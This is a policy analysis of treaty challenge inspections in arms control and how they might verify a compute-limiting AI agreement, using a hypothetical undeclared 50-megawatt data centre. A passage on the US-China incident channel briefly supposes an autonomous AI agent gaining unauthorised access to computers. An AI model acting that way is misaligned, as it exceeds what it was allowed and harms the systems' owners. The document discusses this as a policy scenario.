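| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Any member | Goes ahead unless 31 of 41 Council members object | At least 12 hours | No, but it can limit what inspectors see | None known |

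### Military exercises in Europe

The Stockholm Document, an agreement among the members of both Cold War alliances and Europe's neutral states, was meant to make it harder to prepare a surprise attack under cover of an exercise. States had to announce exercises involving 13,000 troops or more, and a state that suspected an unannounced one could ask to inspect the area.

The original rules required something close to an accusation. Under the text published by CVCE, a Luxembourg archive on European integration, a state could request an inspection only where compliance "is in doubt", and it had to give its reasons. Every participating state received a copy of the request. The host could not delay the inspection by disputing the reasons. It had to reply within 24 hours and admit the team within 36 hours of the request. Up to four inspectors then had 48 hours to survey the area from the ground,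 the air or both. They could not demand access to sensitive points, military installations, ships, vehicles or aircraft. The host paid most of the costs, but not the team's travel to and from the country.

American officers made the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. In April 1988, a British defence minister told parliament that the inspection procedures had been "successfully implemented" (Hansard, 1988). Schärli, who had taken part in the Stockholm negotiations, reviewed 18 inspections. The inspectors' reports suggested that both sides had meant to follow the rules, though he also mentions rumours that some inspections had not reflected the spirit of the agreement.

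The Vienna Document replaced the Stockholm Document in 1990, and governments have revised it several times. The reference to doubt disappeared only in 1994, according to Lachowski's study for SIPRI, *Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in the New Europe* (2004). By then inspections had lost much of their stigma. In 1986 the Warsaw Pact countries had declared that they would not inspect one another, which implied that inspections were for adversaries. Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia abandoned that position in November 1990. The 1999 version (CVCE, 2005) gives each state the right to inspect without having to give reasons.

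Each state has to accept only three inspections a year, and no more than one from the same state. This protects hosts from harassment but leaves little coverage, since three 48-hour visits amount to six days a year. With 55 participating states in 2004, up to 54 governments could compete for Russia's three inspections. Lachowski describes a persistent problem of states using up the quotas in the first months of the year.

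In 2014, Russia's annual quota of Vienna Document inspections ran out during a crisis. On 19 March, the day after Russia annexed Crimea, a Russian official said that a coming visit by a Ukrainian team would be the last such inspection in Russia that year (Interfax's *Defense Ministry* (2014)). For the next nine months, Russia could lawfully refuse any further request, whatever its troops were doing near the Ukrainian border. A quota makes inspections easy to request, but it can run out before a government most wants one.

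Some hosts have refused even within the quota. Armenia declined a Turkish inspection in September 1993, during its war with Azerbaijan. In March 2000 Uzbekistan turned down an American request, citing organisational problems, a military exercise that was using its resources, and the size of the area. In August it refused again, partly because an Italian team had inspected ten days earlier. Moldova claimed *force majeure* (circumstances beyond its control) in rejecting a German request that year. Germany did not accept this. Other states protested or raised the refusals in the security forum of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), but the Vienna Document is a political commitment and provides no penalty.

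Frequent use also does not mean that inspections often find violations. The threshold for announcing exercises fell to 9,000 troops in 1992 and has not changed since. Von Arx (2012), in *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control*, points out that European armies now operate mainly in formations of 3,000 to 5,000. Inspectors could therefore find an unannounced brigade exercise that breaches no rule. Inspections mostly provide reassurance that nothing much larger is going on.

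The Vienna Document also lets a state question another about unusual military activities. The other state must reply within 48 hours, and if the reply is unsatisfactory, the questioning state can call a meeting. Although this procedure involves no access to territory, governments have used it far less than inspections. Von Arx, who coordinated talks on revising the document, counts two uses in the 1990s, while Lachowski describes three by April 1992, all connected with the wars in Yugoslavia. In 2008 Georgia invoked the procedure once and Russia twice before their war that August, without settling anything. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*, many states tried to use it during the Russian build-up around Ukraine in 2021.

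Governments may have used the procedure rarely because troop movements seldom alarmed them. They may also have been reluctant because invoking it means naming a specific concern about a specific neighbour, whereas an inspection can be one of the year's ordinary visits. The German Federal Foreign Office (2025) still describes the Vienna Document as applicable and politically binding for all 57 OSCE states.

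### Two kinds of nuclear access

States that have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA and let inspectors check it. The standard agreement on these inspections, known as safeguards, dates from the early 1970s and also allows a special inspection when the IAEA considers the information a state has provided, including its explanations, inadequate. The IAEA must consult the state at once and agree with it on access. If they cannot agree, the IAEA's Board of Governors, which represents member governments, can decide that access is essential and urgent and call on the state to provide it.

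In 1992 the IAEA carried out a special inspection in Romania at the government's invitation. The communist government overthrown in 1989 had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985, far too little for a bomb. The new government wanted to correct the record and was not itself accused of a violation.

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. IAEA chemists analysed samples from its laboratory at Yongbyon and concluded that it had separated plutonium several times. American satellite photographs suggested that two undeclared sites nearby held waste from this work. The waste might have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made. North Korea said the sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme.

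On 9 February 1993 the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, formally requested a special inspection of the two sites. North Korea refused. On 25 February the Board called on North Korea to comply, and on 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board reported the case to the UN Security Council on 1 April. The Council urged North Korea to cooperate, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect.

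The inspection never took place. A 1994 agreement with the United States let North Korea put off full compliance with its safeguards obligations until much of a promised nuclear power station had been built, and the agreement collapsed before then. The request still clarified the dispute. Refusing access to two named places, after chemical evidence had contradicted its declaration, left North Korea in a weaker position than a general denial would have. The request also led to a crisis in which North Korea nearly left the treaty.

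The IAEA has been cautious since then. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria that the United States identified as a secret nuclear reactor. Syria let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and then refused further access. Some governments and analysts urged the IAEA to request a special inspection, but it did not. In June 2011 the Board found Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement on the evidence already available, though a second visit might have supplied more physical evidence.

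The Additional Protocol, which the Board approved as a model in 1997, makes it easier for inspectors to gain access. A state that accepts it gives the IAEA more information about its nuclear activities and allows "complementary access", visits to check that the state's account is complete. Inspectors usually give 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a nuclear site for another inspection, they can ask to see any other building there with two hours' notice or, in exceptional cases, less. They can look around, measure radiation and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material. The host can arrange managed access, as it can at a chemical plant.

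The IAEA's written notice must state the reason for the visit, but the reason need not be a suspicion. On a nuclear site, the agency can ask for access simply to make sure there is no undeclared material. If it has found an inconsistency, it must normally give the state a chance to explain before it asks for access, and it cannot draw a conclusion until the state has had that chance. Other governments can therefore infer very little from a request about what the IAEA suspects. Inspectors use this right of access dozens of times a year, mostly without publicity.

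Requests for access under the Protocol can still lead to confrontation. In January 2020 Iran, which was applying the Protocol provisionally, refused access to two places where the IAEA suspected past nuclear work. The Board called on Iran to cooperate that June, and inspectors entered the sites in August and September. Their samples contained uranium particles that Iran had not explained. By then complementary access had become almost as accusatory as a special inspection, but unlike North Korea in 1993, Iran eventually let the inspectors in.

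### A test-ban inspection that needs thirty votes

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 also gives every member the right to request an inspection, based on data from the treaty's monitoring network, national technical means or both. But at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members must approve the inspection, and the Council has 96 hours from receiving the request to decide. Twenty-two members can therefore stop an inspection by withholding their votes. Under the chemical weapons rule, an inspection can proceed if as few as 11 members do not vote against it.

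North America and Western Europe would have ten of the seats. If the United States requested an inspection and all ten voted for it, it would still need 20 of the other 41 members. For Lop Nur, it would have had four days to win those votes, with a weak signal from a single seismic station as evidence. A government with strong evidence might get the votes, but an honest doubt might not be enough, even though an inspection is most useful when the evidence is uncertain.

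An inspection is easier to continue than to start. Inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days of approval, and they then continue unless a majority of the whole Council, 26 members, votes to stop them. Drilling into the suspected explosion site requires a separate vote, with at least 26 members in favour.

Each inspection may cover up to 1,000 square kilometres, because seismic data rarely show the exact location of a small explosion. The team, normally no more than 40 people, would look for aftershocks, disturbed ground and radioactive gases that seep out through cracks. One of these gases, xenon-133, has a half-life of about five days, so only about 2 per cent remains after a month. Another, argon-37, has a half-life of 35 days, so about 30 per cent remains after two months. This is why the team must arrive within six days of the request but may stay for 60 days, or 130 with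 an extension. The United States published details of the 2020 event at Lop Nur more than five years afterwards, when both gases would have almost completely decayed.

The treaty's preparatory organisation has rehearsed inspections on a large scale. In 2008 a team spent several weeks at the former Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. In 2014 another team searched nearly 1,000 square kilometres beside the Dead Sea in Jordan for five weeks, with about 150 tonnes of equipment. The team used most of the permitted techniques but did not drill, while other participants played the host government.

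These exercises showed that the organisation could keep a full team working in remote terrain for weeks. They are weaker evidence that inspectors would find a hidden explosion, because nobody had exploded a nuclear device in Jordan and the organisers had to simulate the traces. The exercises also did not test whether a government could persuade 29 others to approve the visit, which may be the hardest part of a real inspection.

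### Biological weapons: accusations without inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. Article V of the Convention obliges members to consult one another about problems, and they later agreed that any member could call a formal meeting to do so. Article VI lets a member complain to the UN Security Council, which can start an investigation.

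Cuba was the first country to call a formal consultative meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention. It said that an American aircraft had released a crop pest, *Thrips palmi*, over the province of Matanzas on 21 October 1996. The United States replied that the plane was a crop-spraying aircraft on its way to Colombia, and that the pilot had released smoke to show his position to a Cuban airliner. The treaty's members met in Geneva in August 1997 under a British chairman, and about a dozen governments later sent him their views. In December he reported that a definitive conclusion was impossible because the question was technically complex and time had passed.

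In June 2022, four months after invading Ukraine, Russia called the second meeting. It alleged that the United States had supported military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. Both countries denied this and said the laboratories worked on public health. The members met in August and September but could not agree on whether the two countries had answered Russia's questions. Russia then made the first complaint under Article VI and proposed that the Security Council's 15 members form a commission to investigate. On 2 November only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

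In both cases members heard the accusation and the reply, but nobody could send inspectors to check either. Russia proposed that the governments on the Council investigate, including itself and one of the countries it accused. Even if the proposal had passed, the findings would have been open to the charge of bias that international inspectors are meant to avoid. But the procedures were easy to start, and Cuba and Russia could use them to make a serious accusation in a formal setting without the risk that inspectors would report finding nothing.

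In the 1990s, governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. *The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits* (Pearson, 1997) follows the debate through official working papers. In 1992 and 1993, a group of experts examined 21 possible measures, including interviews, sampling and audits, but did not decide whether on-site inspections should investigate suspected violations or confirm compliance. India suggested unannounced visits to any site, declared or not. Iran suggested that the World Health Organization monitor declared laboratories every year. In 1994, the European Union proposed both "information visits" to declared sites and short-notice inspections.

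Pearson argued that visits without an accusation were essential because inspectors could learn over time what a country's normal biological work looked like and notice anything that did not fit. Governments could also use the visits to clear up small doubts before they became charges. The negotiations ended in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft agreement, arguing that the measures would not catch cheats and would put US biodefence work and companies' secrets at risk. The draft included visits that implied no suspicion, so the United States was objecting to the access itself.

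### What a count of treaty rules can show

The cases above are few, and most have some special feature. Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre has collected a wider sample. Its *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a database that goes back to 1817 and includes a separate dataset on how treaties check compliance. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) analyses 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015.

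Their main finding is that an international body provides the inspectors more often in treaties with more than two members (47.4 per cent of mechanisms) than in treaties between two states (4.9 per cent). In two-state treaties, the parties inspect each other in 95 per cent of mechanisms. If every mechanism belongs to one of these two groups of treaties, the shares with international inspectors correspond to 18 out of 38 and 3 out of 61. International inspectors also use remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties.

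This pattern makes sense because two governments can trade visits, but dozens would struggle to organise inspections of one another, and a report from an international body is harder to dismiss as hostile. The Vienna Document shows that many states can inspect one another without such a body, though with small teams and strict quotas. However, the percentages are based on what negotiators wrote into treaties, so they do not show which arrangement works better. Treaties with many members also differ from two-party treaties in their subject, their date and how much their members trust one another.

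The counts do not show how often anyone used a right, because a mechanism that sends inspectors out every week and one that nobody has ever invoked each count once. They also do not show how often states refused, what the inspectors found or whether the threat of a visit deterred anyone. In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026) use the same database to score 31 agreements on the strength of their verification, based partly on whether inspections are automatic or only on request. Users can change the ranking by changing the weight of each feature. But because the scores are based on treaty rules, an unused inspection right can still score highly.

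Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that all ten clauses in the data that forbid interference with national technical means come from two-party treaties. But Article IV of the test ban treaty, which has many members, also contains such a prohibition. The coders may have left it out because the treaty is not in force, or they may have classified it differently. With only ten clauses in the data, a single coding decision like this makes a difference.

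The three researchers also write that challenge inspections go unused when a violator has a powerful protector, so verification should not depend on a state's willingness to accuse. The claim about protectors cannot be tested with the counts they report, which omit suspicions that governments chose not to pursue. The cases give more support to the claim about accusation.

### Intrusion or accusation?

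Intrusiveness alone does not seem to explain how often inspection rights are used. Under complementary access, IAEA inspectors can enter buildings at two hours' notice and take samples that may reveal work done years earlier. The IAEA uses this right all the time. It has hardly ever used special inspections, which can be no more intrusive but amount to a declaration that the state's account is inadequate. Governments also use the Vienna Document's consultation procedure less than inspections, even though it is less intrusive.

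Both comparisons have weaknesses. Serious suspicions are rarer than ordinary checks, so a right reserved for them will always be used less. The Additional Protocol also made special inspections less necessary, because the IAEA can now resolve many doubts through complementary access. Vienna Document inspections imply no accusation and are also undemanding, so their popularity cannot show which quality matters more.

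The Stockholm Document is the best evidence that reluctance to accuse another state does not by itself explain why on-request inspections go unused. For years governments requested inspections under it, although they had to declare a doubt about compliance and tell every other participant. They seem to have treated this as a formality. The inspections were short and cheap, every state had the same right to them, no council voted on the result, and nobody was embarrassed when a team found nothing. Cuba and Russia were also willing to accuse the United States in public when no inspectors could prove them wrong.

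Governments therefore seem to avoid making a public charge that an inspection may then fail to support. A chemical weapons challenge inspection carries this risk. So would a test-ban inspection, and the government requesting it could also lose the vote on sending inspectors. The IAEA faces a similar risk because it depends on governments for money, information and access, which may be one reason it did not press for a special inspection in Syria.

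Governments worry more about intrusion when they negotiate an agreement than when they use it. They kept sensitive military sites out of the Vienna Document inspections and gave up on creating inspections for biological weapons in 2001. About 140 states have brought the Additional Protocol into force, but Brazil and Egypt were outside it in 2025. States that accept regular access may find it easier to admit inspectors when a suspicion arises. But those with the most to hide can often stay out of the protocol, and for them a special inspection may be the only kind the IAEA can request.

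## Asking about a suspect data centre: questions, requests and votes

No treaty limits the compute that a state or company may use to train an AI model, so anyone designing inspections for such a treaty has to work with a hypothetical case. Suppose a treaty caps training compute and obliges its members to declare every large computing site. Satellite photographs show that one member has put up a long, windowless building with rows of cooling units and its own substation. Regional grid records suggest the building uses about 50 megawatts, and the member has not declared the site.

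The power figure gives a rough count of chips. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, draws up to 700 watts alone. Nvidia rates an eight-chip server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or almost 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Adding 10 per cent for cooling and electrical losses brings this to about 1.4 kilowatts, so 50 megawatts would run about 36,000 chips, or nearer 30,000 with less efficient cooling. Newer chips draw more power but do more calculation per watt, so the same power would run fewer of them but provide more compute.

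In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published a draft agreement that would cover such a site. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) abbreviates it, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) presented the proposal in conference proceedings in July 2026. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and require members to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The suspect building would have more than 2,000 times that much computing power.

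The agreement's drafters estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same efficiency, 36,000 H100s would need less than eight hours. Large clusters lose more time to communication and breakdowns, but even at a tenth of that efficiency the run would take little more than three days. The inspectors in the fictional Chamberlain case took almost six days to reach the factory floor after the request. An inspection is therefore unlikely to interrupt a first prohibited run, but it could establish what the building is before the owner attempts many more.

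### What to ask

The building could have several explanations:

- It is a cryptocurrency mine, whose specialised chips cannot train AI models.
- It is an ordinary data centre for websites, banking or storage, with few AI chips.
- It is a supercomputer for weather forecasting or scientific research.
- It is a military or intelligence centre that does no AI training, and the government does not want to discuss it.
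- It runs existing AI models for paying customers, and the owner failed to declare it.
- A company built it without telling its own government.

Some of these explanations would still involve a breach. A site that only runs existing models, or a supercomputer with enough AI chips, could comply with the training cap but still break the declaration rule. But none of them would mean that the government was secretly training a prohibited model. A clarification request should therefore ask for details that distinguish one explanation from another.

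| Question | Documents to request | How other states could check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns and runs the site? | Ownership papers, building permits | Company registers, dated satellite images |
| Which chips are inside, and who supplied them? | Invoices, serial numbers, delivery dates | Manufacturers' sales records, export licences |
| How much power has the operator bought and used? | Supply contracts, hourly meter readings | Grid data, heat images |
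| Who are the customers? | Names of the largest customers and their shares of use | Enquiries to the customers' governments |
| What work have the chips done? | Job records for recent months | Partly from power use, otherwise only on site |

The question about chips is probably the most useful. Under the MIRI agreement, each member would keep a register of its clusters, with serial numbers where available, updated at least every 90 days, and would give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A government that admitted to having 36,000 AI chips in the building would have to explain why they were not in the register. If it claimed to have mining machines instead, it could show the invoices, and the requesting state could compare them with the manufacturer's sales records.

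Power records can support or weaken an explanation but seldom prove or disprove it. Cryptocurrency miners often switch off when electricity becomes expensive, whereas a long training run tends to use power steadily for days or weeks. An operator who knows what analysts look for could imitate either pattern.

Questions about workloads are more sensitive than questions about the owner or the chips, because job records can reveal commercial or intelligence secrets. The requesting state could ask about the owner and the chips first, and request job records only if the answers leave serious doubt. If the chips are unsuitable for AI, it has little reason to ask what they are running.

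The requesting state also has to decide how much of its evidence to disclose. Naming the coordinates reveals little, since commercial satellites photograph much of the world, but sharing the grid records might expose an informant. However, a question as vague as the early American ones about Russia's 9M729 missile would invite an equally vague reply. The requesting state could give the location and its estimate of the power use without explaining how it made the estimate.

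The MIRI agreement would give the other government 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify it, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The drafters chose the shorter limit because computing moves quickly, and they think even five days may be too long. But an honest government could need more time, because a private company may own the data centre and officials would have to get the documents from it, whereas soldiers ran the missile silos that worried American analysts in the 1970s. A sensible rule might require the owner's name and the type of chip within five days and allow longer for detailed records.

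The requesting state would have to share its concern with the agreement's Executive Council and Director-General at the same time, so there is no formal stage for a private question. It could still ask quietly beforehand. If the government it asks then discovers that a company has been hiding the site, the agreement requires that government to halt any prohibited run and report it. The government could then answer by correcting the company's breach, without having to admit one of its own.

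### Why declared sites need fewer requests

Members of the MIRI agreement would accept continuous verification at declared sites, whether or not anyone suspected a violation. This might include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power use and network traffic. Inspectors could also have the operator's declared work rerun to check whether it matched the description. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site before it started.

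The INF Treaty provides a precedent for inspections that do not require an accusation. As Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched the trucks that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

With this kind of monitoring, people already at a declared site would be the first to look into a doubt about it, so on-request inspections would mainly serve to check undeclared sites like the 50-megawatt building. Inspectors would also have a simpler job at such a site if the treaty bans undeclared clusters altogether, because they could establish a breach by identifying and counting the chips. They would not have to judge what a system can do. The Uppsala paper argues that the need for this judgement makes AI harder to inspect than chemical weapons, because the same chips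 can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

The MIRI agreement also treats unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to create superintelligence. That would avoid a dispute like the one over the Krasnoyarsk radar, in which the two sides argued for years about what the radar was for.

Declared sites would still raise some suspicions. The agreement allows military and intelligence data centres to give foreign inspectors less physical access and rely more on automated checks. A government could try to hide a prohibited run in one of them, and the secrecy that had reduced the monitoring would also hinder a request to inspect it.

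Demand for inspections would probably peak at the start. Members would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find their clusters, list them and move them into declared facilities. During those months, other governments would have many unlisted sites to ask about and little experience in judging which answers to trust.

### Who decides whether inspectors go

In an earlier MIRI draft, a majority of the Executive Council could approve a challenge inspection, and officials of a new international authority would carry it out. MIRI's November 2025 agreement requires consensus instead. Its Council initially has two members, the United States and China, and the agreement does not exclude the suspected state from the vote. If the 50-megawatt building stood in either country, the inspection could go ahead only if that country agreed.

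The old majority rule would not help a Council of two, because a majority would require both votes. The size of the Council and the voting rule have to be considered together, as the table shows. The table assumes that the requesting and suspected states both sit on the Council. Under the consensus and majority rules, both may vote, and the suspected state opposes the inspection. The red-light column uses the chemical weapons rule, under which neither state may vote and three quarters of all members must object to stop an inspection.

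| Council members | Consensus | Simple majority | Red-light vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Blocked | Blocked | Goes ahead automatically |
| 5 | Blocked | Needs 2 of the 3 others | Goes ahead automatically |
| 15 | Blocked | Needs 7 of the 13 others | Goes ahead if 2 of the 13 others do not object |
| 41 | Blocked | Needs 20 of the 39 others | Goes ahead if 9 of the 39 others do not object |

On a larger Council, a majority rule would have the same weakness as the test ban treaty's thirty-vote requirement, because most members could not check photographs and a power estimate for themselves. A red-light vote suits such evidence better, but on a very small Council it could not stop any request, so the treaty would need some other protection against abuse.

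The MIRI agreement gives each power a veto because the United States and China were expected to join only if the agreement suited their security interests, and because it was meant to take as little autonomy from them as possible. Each would also run its own verification effort with its intelligence services and receive everything that the agreement's technical staff collected. If a request were blocked, either government could still watch the building from space and could treat the veto as evidence. But by the time of a veto, intelligence from a distance would already have failed to answer the question.

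Other countries would be in a weaker position. A third state that suspected a site in China would need China's consent, and China could also protect a site in a friendly country. The procedure would work best against states that neither power wanted to shield, but those states are unlikely to own many of the world's largest data centres.

The agreement partly addresses governments' reluctance to accuse one another by letting the Council propose an inspection based on its staff's analysis, without a request from any state. Protected whistleblowers, whom the agreement would offer asylum, could supply some of the information. Both Council members would still have to approve the inspection, so either could block it.

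The inspection article requires "credible information" without defining it, and sets no deadline for the Council's decision. The chemical weapons rule gives its council 12 hours, and the test ban treaty gives its council 96. Without a deadline, a member that did not want to cast an embarrassing veto could keep asking for more information.

### Approving the inspectors

Once the Council calls for an inspection, the host would have 24 hours to grant access, compared with 108 hours under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the meantime, officials from a member state could watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it.

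Both the inspected and requesting states would have to approve the team. The agreement's staff would keep lists of approved inspectors, which suggests the drafters expected governments to settle the names in advance. But the text does not prohibit a host from withdrawing its approval after learning which site the inspectors want to see. It also does not specify what happens to the 24-hour deadline if the two governments cannot agree on a team.

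The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members object to individual inspectors beforehand, but a host that has received notice of an inspection may not remove anyone from the team. An AI treaty could adopt the same rule and require each state to accept a minimum number of inspectors, so that no state could reject the whole pool.

The pool of qualified inspectors might be small to begin with. According to the Uppsala paper, inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Many of the people who can tell a training run from other work would have worked for the inspected company's competitors. A host could object to them for a legitimate reason and still leave the inspectorate short of expertise.

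### Twenty inspections a year

Under both MIRI drafts, a country would host at most 20 challenge inspections a year, or about one every 18 days. The Vienna Document requires a state to accept only three a year. But the limit in the MIRI drafts would be the same for a country with two data centres as for one with hundreds.

A violator could also spread its chips across more sites than other governments can inspect. Instead of one building with 36,000 chips, it could use 36 buildings with 1,000 chips each, drawing about 1.4 megawatts apiece. MIRI's researchers think intelligence services could probably find sites with about 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about sites with 1,000. Even if other governments suspected all 36 buildings, they could inspect only 20 in a year. Splitting the chips would make training slower and harder, and the agreement would ban research on training models across scattered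 sites, but such training would still be possible.

A friendly government could use up the quota too, if the treaty counts every inspection against the same limit. Reserving some inspections for each requesting state would prevent this. It would also help not to count inspections that find an undeclared cluster, so that a country caught with one hidden site could not then use the quota to refuse further inspections.

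A quota can also replace a vote. If each Council member had a right to, say, five inspections a year in the other's territory without approval, the limit would protect the host from harassment, and the requesting state would not need its rival's consent. Inspections under the Stockholm Document worked in much the same way, with no vote and a small annual limit. However, a government could use some of its five inspections for spying, which managed access would have to contain.

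### Alarms without an accuser

Under the Uppsala proposal, measurements would trigger some inspections without a vote. A global network would collect power-grid data, records of chip exports, cloud-computing usage patterns, and information that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit sites that showed anomalies, make routine visits to the most important facilities, and respond to requests from states. An unusual reading above an agreed threshold would trigger a challenge inspection without any government having to make an accusation, so no government would lose face if the site turned out to be a cryptocurrency mine.

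The proposal leaves the hardest part, calibrating the triggers, to later work. Suppose, for illustration, that the network watches 1,000 undeclared sites with heavy power use, and that two contain prohibited clusters. The trigger detects 95 per cent of the prohibited sites and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. It would produce about 22 alerts, about 20 of them false. If the sites were all in one country, the alerts would exceed a year's quota under the MIRI agreement, and inspectors would spend most of their time at sites without prohibited clusters.

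Asking for an explanation before each visit would improve these odds. If innocent owners could clear up four fifths of the false alerts by producing invoices and power contracts, four false alerts would remain alongside the two real ones, and inspectors would find a violation at about one site in three instead of one in eleven. This assumes guilty owners could not produce convincing papers, though some could. Even so, it seems better for an alert to start a clarification request automatically, and lead to an inspection only if the answer is inadequate, than to send inspectors at once.

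Automatic triggers can also miss suspect sites. A site with its own gas turbines would not appear in grid data, and those data come from the government that may be cheating. Export records would not cover chips made and used in the same country, and this gap could grow because China has an emerging chip industry. Governments that knew the threshold could keep each site just below it, but if it were kept secret, they could complain of being accused on the basis of a formula they could not see.

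Agreeing on the threshold would still be a political choice, since each member would know roughly which of its own sites were likely to cross it. The IAEA's experience with complementary access supports the idea that inspectors can visit more easily when the visit implies no guilt. But the agency's staff decide when to ask for access and can use their judgment about a strange reading, which a fixed formula would not allow.

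### Sites outside the treaty

If the building stood in a country that had not joined, its government would have no duty to answer questions. MIRI's Council could still ask it for information, and members would be encouraged but not required to share information from their own satellites. Inspectors could enter only if the government invited them. Taiwan, for example, is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an arrangement that includes the United States. The drafters suggest something similar for Taiwan under an AI agreement, since it makes most of the world's AI chips.

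The questions could still go to a member state if the site's owner, supplier or main customer came from one. A treaty could require members to answer for companies under their jurisdiction wherever the chips were. The request about the 50-megawatt building would then go to the customer's government, which could demand the company's rental contracts and job records without entering the building. This would not work if the customer were the host country's own government.

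On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rules, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). If a treaty allowed requests to the same companies for the same rental records, its negotiators would need to persuade China that it was not another form of export control.

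The MIRI agreement is meant to keep this problem small by denying non-members AI chips and the machines that make them. A country that wanted chips would have to join and accept monitoring. This would work better for future sales than for chips a country already owned.

### What governments have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks and warn each other about incidents, but they have not agreed to limit training compute or let anyone inspect a data centre.

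Earlier talks between the United States and China went badly. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland at which the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said China naturally viewed American proposals for limits as "a trap". The two governments still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals with its ability to break into computer systems.

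At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". The two governments' texts are otherwise almost identical, and both are short. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, noted that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

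Analysts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to deal with accidents and attacks. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy, suggested it could be used if an autonomous AI agent gained unauthorised access to computers in either country. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the US-China relationship could accommodate.

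In a speech reported on 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China had begun the work by establishing the dialogue. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That could give their specialists shared terms for asking about training, but it would not oblige either side to answer.

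Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on safety management but gave no terms. The AsiaOne account of Bessent's remarks does not mention a broader agreement, or say whether the dialogue held the round of talks that both governments had promised for November. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

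A state that uses an incident channel to warn its rival about a runaway AI agent is reporting an accident that both usually want to contain, whereas a clarification request about an undeclared building questions the rival's honesty, with no AI treaty to base the question on. The Standing Consultative Commission handled both kinds of issue because its founders made it responsible for an agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war as well as the limits on missiles. Washington and Beijing could also use the AI channel for questions about unexplained computing sites, with voluntary answers at first, though each side would still need to know what the other had promised not to build.

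## Inspecting a data centre at short notice

Suppose the government hosting the undeclared 50-megawatt building fails to explain it, and inspectors get permission to go in. No treaty sets out what they should do there, but researchers have proposed most of the methods they would need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections, but only three include re-running declared computing jobs.

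The table lists the steps in a sensible order, from the gates to the most intrusive test.

| Step | What it can show | What it exposes | Possible today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the exits and secure power and network records | Whether hardware leaves, and when the site was busy | Visitors and daily load | Yes at the gates, only partly for data |
| Confirm the layout | Rooms or cables that the host left out | Security and cluster design | Yes |
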